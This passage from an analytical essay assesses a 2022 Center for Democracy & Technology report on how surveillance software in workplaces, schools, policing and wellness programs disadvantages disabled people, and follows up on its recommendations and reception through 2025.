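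An employer who rejected all 135 people flagged for a predicted illness would discriminate against the 40 who would develop it and the 95 who never would. Brown and colleagues warn that employers, landlords and dating sites might use such predictions, but they give no example of this happening. They say Facebook already scans posts for signs of suicide risk and alerts emergency responders without asking for users' consent. Some suicidal people beg their friends not to report their posts, because Facebook may restrict their accounts, so even a system intended to help can discourage people from asking for help.

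### Pace and breaks at work

Bossware records measures such as packages scanned, keys pressed or minutes away from the screen, and often counts rest as a failure to work. Suppose a call center allows 30 minutes of idle time per shift. A worker with ulcerative colitis who takes six seven-minute bathroom breaks uses 42 minutes and gets a warning, even if she handles as many calls as her colleagues. Brown and colleagues say such systems can lead to docked pay, lost promotions and sometimes automatic dismissal. People who need longer to process information may face the same penalties.

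A fast pace can also cause disability through repetitive strain or accidents, and the other danger is stress. Psychologists use the term "job strain" for work that combines high demands with little control over how to meet them. Brown and colleagues cite research linking job strain to heart disease risk and common mental disorders, but the heart study they cite looked at petrochemical workers, not people under software surveillance. They acknowledge that the federal institute that researches workplace safety had published no study of bossware specifically. Software that sets the pace and counts every pause very plausibly increases job strain, but in 2022 this was an inference from research on other causes of stress.

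The report includes a first-person account from Alma, a pseudonym for a disabled academic who advised students and needed breaks between meetings. Alma's supervisor had administrator access to Alma's Outlook calendar and online activity, saw the breaks, and began to micromanage Alma's schedule and tasks. The supervisor could also see records in the advising software, and managers treated the number of student meetings as a measure of success. Alma responded by surveying students, whose answers showed that the meetings had been good, though there were fewer of them.

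A supervisor determined to stop Alma from resting could have used a paper diary, though the software made this easier to do unnoticed. The meeting count is closer to the report's main criticism, because it would penalize an adviser who needs breaks even if the manager were sympathetic.

Later research broadly supports the report's claims. *The Intersection of Technology, Disability Rights and Worker Rights*, produced for National Disability Institute and New Disabled South, draws on 30 interviews, nine focus groups and a national survey, with a focus on manufacturing, warehouses, retail and delivery. It concludes that surveillance makes micromanagement easier, falls mainly on the employees with the least power, and speeds up work in ways that raise the risk of injury. It also identifies possible benefits, such as sensors that detect dangerous heat or bad air, and AI tools that help disabled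 people work more independently.

Interviews and focus groups are better evidence than a single story about a calendar, but they can't show how much monitoring adds to the injury rate, or whether disabled workers get hurt more often than non-disabled colleagues under the same system. Answering those questions would require injury records from similar workplaces with and without the software, broken down by disability.

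### What the law offers workers

The ADA does not prohibit bossware, but Brown and colleagues argue that an employer breaks the law by using it to target or unfairly disadvantage disabled workers, or by giving them no chance to request an accommodation. The call center worker could ask her employer to raise the idle limit, which should rarely cause undue hardship, or to judge her on calls handled. But as with remote exams, she would usually have to disclose something about her condition and know what the program counts.

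Workplace safety law covers workers whether or not they are disabled, but gives them weaker legal options. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from "recognized hazards". Brown and colleagues argue that repetitive injuries, fatigue and job strain qualify, because federal researchers have documented their dangers. Yet the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had no specific standard for these harms, and its enforcement powers are limited. Workers can complain to the agency, but they can't sue their employers under the act, even if the agency does nothing.

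### Wellness programs

Some employers reward workers for losing weight, lowering their blood pressure or walking a certain number of steps a day. An app may track their progress and share it with the employer. A worker who uses a wheelchair can decline to join a walking program and lose the reward, or join and fail to meet its goal. Some employers also add insurance surcharges for people who opt out. Workers who join may also give up privacy. Houston required city employees to give an online wellness company details of their disease history and drug use, under a form that allowed the company to share information with third parties.

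Brown and colleagues say that a 2016 rule from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA at work, required employers to offer incentives equally to disabled and nondisabled workers. They don't mention that the EEOC removed the rule's incentive provisions, effective January 2019, before they wrote. Those provisions had let employers offer rewards or penalties worth up to 30% of the cost of individual health coverage while still calling a wellness program voluntary. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued, and in 2017 a federal court found that the EEOC had not justified the 30% figure.

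The omission makes the report's account out of date, since after 2019 the EEOC's rule no longer set a maximum reward or penalty for voluntary programs. But the ruling strengthens the report's argument, because a worker who would lose a large sum by keeping her medical history private has not freely chosen to disclose it.

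## What did the report recommend, and what came of it?

Brown and colleagues make 17 recommendations: six on schools, four on the criminal legal system, four on health care and three on work. The table groups them by remedy.

| Remedy | Who should act | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a use | Police departments | End discriminatory predictive policing |
| | Employers, landlords and property managers | Stop using arrest records in screening |
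| | Insurers and others | Stop using medical data to discriminate against disabled and chronically ill people |
| Limit data or allow refusal | Schools | Let families opt out of invasive monitoring, and give students webcam shutters |
| | Employers, landlords and property managers | Consider only recent, relevant eviction and conviction records, and only at the final stage |
| | Developers and medical professionals | Collect and share the minimum, and let patients opt out of sharing |
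| | Researchers and developers | Get consent before using social media data to predict disabilities |
| | States | Clarify that EVV does not require precise GPS data, and protect people from having to disclose it |
| Consult, check and explain | Schools | Consult disabled people and get external audits before buying software |
| | Schools | Reassess the software often after buying it |
| | Schools | Explain the software to students and parents, and apply it flexibly |
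| | Schools | Make accommodations easy to get |
| | Courts | Make sure people facing loss of liberty, and their lawyers, can understand and dispute risk scores |
| Issue guidance, research or standards | Departments of Justice and Education | Clarify how disability law applies when technology leads to monitoring or discipline |
| | EEOC, Department of Labor and other regulators | Clarify how wellness programs must comply with discrimination law |
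| | National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) | Study how bossware affects health |
| | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Require employers to eliminate bossware's harmful effects |

Brown and colleagues make no recommendations to the companies that sell monitoring software to schools, and they address all three workplace recommendations to government agencies rather than to employers who use bossware.

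The request to police is also unclear because it covers "discriminatory" predictive policing tools, and a police chief could reply that the department's own tool isn't discriminatory. Brown and colleagues probably want something broader, since they suggest moving money from predictive policing to services outside the police, such as peer-led mental health care. But they never explicitly say that police should stop using all predictive policing tools.

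### Reform or prohibition

In the school recommendations, Brown and colleagues assume that monitoring will continue, with better checks and more choice. They are much more hostile to it in the report's conclusion, where they warn against "suspect promises" that software can audit itself for bias and want policymakers to change the policies that make surveillance seem necessary. In the CSIS interview later that year, Shetty said CDT had supported a ban on automated proctoring and a moratorium on police use of face recognition until strong protections existed. Neither measure is among the report's 17 recommendations.

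The report's advice on audits is more consistent than it first seems, because schools are supposed to get external audits before they buy software. After that, they need only "frequently assess" it, and Brown and colleagues don't say who should do so. A school with no data analyst would probably ask the vendor, which is close to letting the vendor audit itself.

They also rightly doubt that equalizing outcomes would be enough. If exam software flags 15% of disabled students and 5% of everyone else, the vendor could close the gap by flagging more nondisabled students, which would help nobody.

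The strongest argument for reform is that it can help students now. A school halfway through a contract can still hand out webcam shutters, approve breaks in advance and stop using the software's flags as grounds for discipline. Remote exams also matter to some disabled people, including the plaintiffs in *Gordon*. A ban on automated proctoring would still let human proctors watch remote exams, but human proctors cost more, so some institutions might drop remote exams.

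Supporters of a ban can answer that opting out is often a poor choice. A student who refuses the software may have to take the exam in person, which the *Gordon* plaintiffs were trying to avoid. If most of those who refuse are disabled, refusing may also reveal a disability. Brown and colleagues recognize this problem in workplace wellness programs and want regulators to make sure that employers don't single out disabled people for declining, but they don't raise the same concern about schools.

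A ban also protects students while researchers are still debating the size of the harm. In the CSIS interview, Shetty said institutions should refuse tools with documented harms and stop using any tool whose risks they can't remedy. The report's conclusion also points to removing the need for the tool. A professor who replaces a closed-book exam with a take-home essay no longer needs software to track students' eyes, though this wouldn't work for a licensing exam that has to test memory.

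### Can anyone audit for disability bias?

Reform depends on audits, which usually require knowing who is disabled. In the CDT report *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024) argue that the missing data leave auditing "minimally useful". Some datasets don't record disability. Others leave out people in group homes, jails and prisons, or rely on questionnaires that don't work with screen readers.

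Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. Aboulafia and colleagues cite a study in which 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment but only 12% identified as a person with a disability, so fewer than one in five people with a condition identified as disabled. The wording of a question also affects the count. The Census Bureau recently proposed counting only people who had "a lot of difficulty" with an activity or couldn't do it at all. Critics said this would cut the official number of disabled Americans by nearly 40%, and the bureau dropped the plan.

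Good records wouldn't be enough on their own, because disabilities differ so much. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam and 150 of them are disabled. The software flags 5% of students in general, but 15% of the ten who have a condition that causes involuntary eye movements. Among all 150 disabled students, an auditor would expect

10 × 0.15 + 140 × 0.05 = 8.5 flags

which is a rate of 5.7%, compared with 5% for everyone else. The software would look nearly fair, although it flags one group three times as often as it should.

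Looking only at the ten students wouldn't help much either. If the flags are independent, there is about a one in five chance that the software flags none of them in a given exam. The auditor would need records from many exams that list each student's particular disability, and Brown said disabled people have good reason to fear that sort of file.

Some tools can be tested without this problem. The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a set of principles for automated systems, suggests testing systems on a sample of users. A few dozen paid volunteers with eye-movement conditions could each take several mock exams. This would probably reveal a threefold difference without any school having to keep a list of disabled students.

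Predictive policing is much harder to test this way, because the alleged harm comes from years of stops and arrests, which volunteers can't act out. So the shortage of data is a better argument for banning predictive policing than for banning exam software, since vendors can test exam software and have little excuse if they haven't.

When auditors need personal data, the White House recommends keeping demographic information apart from the data the system uses. Aboulafia and colleagues want researchers to collect disability data wherever they already collect data on age, race or gender, but to gather no more than they need, use it only for the agreed purpose and delete it on request. They also advise auditors to use imperfect data while they improve it, and add that none of this should excuse mass surveillance.

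This changes CDT's emphasis. In 2022 Brown and colleagues mostly wanted institutions to know less about disabled people, whereas two years later CDT wanted researchers to know more. Both positions make sense if researchers use the new data to test the tools, but a school or employer that holds such data could be tempted to use them for something else.

### Guidance for schools

The report recommended that the Justice and Education Departments explain how disability law applies when technology leads a school to discipline a student. For example, a school considering serious discipline may first have to decide whether the student's behavior came from a disability. Brown and colleagues wanted the departments to confirm that this rule still applies when monitoring software prompted the discipline.

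When the White House released its blueprint in October 2022, the Education Department promised guidance on AI in teaching and learning, which is a different subject. Advocates said in a coalition letter published by CDT (2023) that protections in education were still needed and had become more urgent with the spread of generative AI.

In *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem*, a report from CDT and the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD), Aboulafia and Claypool (2025) do not mention any guidance that met the 2022 request. They make a more modest request, asking the Education Department to collect information on monitoring software, encourage audits that include disability, and publish what it learns. They wrote in March 2025 and already saw a decline in the federal government's "regulatory ambition". Federal policy may have changed again since.

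In March 2024, the Justice Department settled with the schools in Pasco County, Florida, over allegations that their threat assessments led to police referrals and other practices that discriminated against disabled students. This is the same county where the sheriff kept secret lists of students. The settlement supports the view that existing law covers threat assessment, but nothing shows that the 2022 report prompted it.

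Meanwhile, the share of teachers who said their school monitored students' online activity rose from 81% in CDT's earlier survey to 88% in the 2023 survey that Aboulafia and Claypool cite. In the newer survey, 44% of special education teachers knew of a student who got in trouble for how they responded to an alert, compared with 32% of other teachers. Fifty-five percent of special education teachers said their school used data to predict which students might commit crimes or violence, compared with 21% of others.

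These gaps are suggestive, but they compare teachers rather than students. Teachers at the same school should give the same answer about whether it uses predictive software, so part of the second gap may arise because special education teachers hear more about the software or work in different schools. A count of flagged students by disability would be much better evidence.

### Guidance for employers

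In May 2022, shortly before the report came out, the EEOC and the Justice Department issued two guidance documents on preventing algorithms from discriminating against disabled jobseekers and employees. The report can't have caused them, but earlier advocacy may have contributed. The Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the guidance in the same newsletter that announced the report, and said the guidance followed long-standing calls from CDT, AAPD and others.

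The report recommended issuing guidance on wellness programs. Aboulafia and Claypool do not repeat that recommendation, but they want the EEOC to remind employers in new guidance that AI hiring tools may violate the ADA, and they want employers to tell workers when they use such tools. It is unclear whether either agency still endorsed its 2022 document in late 2026. Withdrawing the documents would make the law harder for employers and workers to understand, but it would not change the ADA.

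Shetty pointed out in the CSIS interview that landlords kept using criminal records that don't show a conviction even while the federal housing department was advising against it. Ending the use of arrest records, as the report requested, would therefore need enforcement as well as clearer advice.

### Bossware, EVV and policing

Aboulafia and Claypool no longer ask for an OSHA standard on bossware, which would be stronger than guidance because employers would have to follow it. They also don't repeat the request for NIOSH research. That is a pity, since research on injuries under bossware would help settle one of the main questions the 2022 report left open.

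States could already run electronic visit verification (EVV) without GPS, so the report's request that they say so was a small one. The second half of the recommendation, protecting people from forced disclosure, would change more. Colorado's call-in option lets some people avoid GPS, but it isn't a general limit on location data. Federal auditors also pushed for more detailed visit records in Colorado, which conflicted with the report.

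CDT seems to have softened its position on predictive policing. In 2022 Brown and colleagues said police departments "must end" discriminatory tools. In 2025 Aboulafia and Claypool said federal police must follow the government's rules for reducing AI risks or abandon the tools. Those rules came from White House memos, which a new administration can replace, and they didn't bind state or local police. Aboulafia and Claypool suggested that the Justice Department consider requiring local departments to follow them as a condition of federal grants.

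This approach gives local police a financial reason to comply, and it may be easier to get adopted than a ban. It would also let a department keep a tool after completing the required steps, which is what critics of self-auditing fear. Los Angeles and Chicago had ended their best-known programs by 2020, before CDT published the report, so the report could not have influenced those decisions.

### Reception

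The early notices mostly repeated the report's claims. *Algorithmic decision-making technology may discriminate against disabled people*, a news item from IAPP, the association for privacy professionals, summarizes the findings in a few sentences without assessing them. IAPP also listed the report in its resource center, where members could earn two continuing-education credits for it. The Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit that supports social research, reprinted the opening of the report's introduction without comment.

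The CSIS interview let Brown and Shetty speak at greater length, and the host, Caitlin Chin, asked useful questions about whether some tools might be acceptable with safeguards. But Chin largely agreed with them and didn't press them on the evidence. None of these pieces criticizes the report, but they are summaries or friendly interviews rather than reviews, so they give little indication of whether specialists found it convincing.

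The report may have had more influence on the White House. The White House blueprint describes a concern that remote proctoring systems flag disabled people because they need longer breaks, screen readers or dictation software. The wording is very close to Brown and colleagues', but this doesn't show that the drafters used the 2022 report. Both documents attribute the concern to the National Disabled Law Students Association, which surveyed students about the 2020 bar exam, and Brown had already written about proctoring for CDT in November 2020.

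The blueprint also calls for testing that covers disability and for checking whether recorded data act as proxies. Under it, organizations should reconsider using a system if they can't adequately reduce the disparities it causes. This is close to Shetty's position, but the blueprint's expectations aren't binding. In the accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), the White House acknowledged that automated tools had falsely accused students of cheating.

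Brown took the report's argument to the Federal Trade Commission in a September 2022 statement, asking the agency to explicitly address the risks to disabled and LGBTQ people in any rules it proposed on data practices and algorithms. Because Brown co-wrote the report, the statement shows how CDT used the work, not how others received it.

The same caution applies to CDT's own later citations of the report. Aboulafia and Claypool cite the 2022 report for its account of predictive policing and extend its approach to public benefits, transportation and hospital algorithms. They say more than it does about how AI helps disabled people, such as through captions and personalized lessons. They also fill one gap in the original recommendations by asking developers of school software to test it for disability bias before selling it.

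A less welcome change is that Aboulafia and Claypool's advice leaves the people the tools may harm to do more to protect themselves. In 2022 Brown and colleagues asked courts to ensure that people facing loss of liberty could understand and dispute risk scores. Aboulafia and Claypool give that job to defense lawyers, and advise disabled defendants to consider telling their lawyers about their disabilities. They also encourage disabled workers to learn their employment rights, and people whose benefits are cut to keep records. This advice is sensible when agencies are unlikely to act.

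Lawsuits can sometimes force a change before regulators act. After an Arkansas algorithm drastically cut disabled people's home care hours, legal aid lawyers sued the state and won. Aboulafia and Claypool suggest that lawyers in home care eligibility cases consider procedural and due process claims as well as disability discrimination claims. A client can then argue that the state cut her hours without a fair process, and may not have to prove that the algorithm treats disabled people worse than others.
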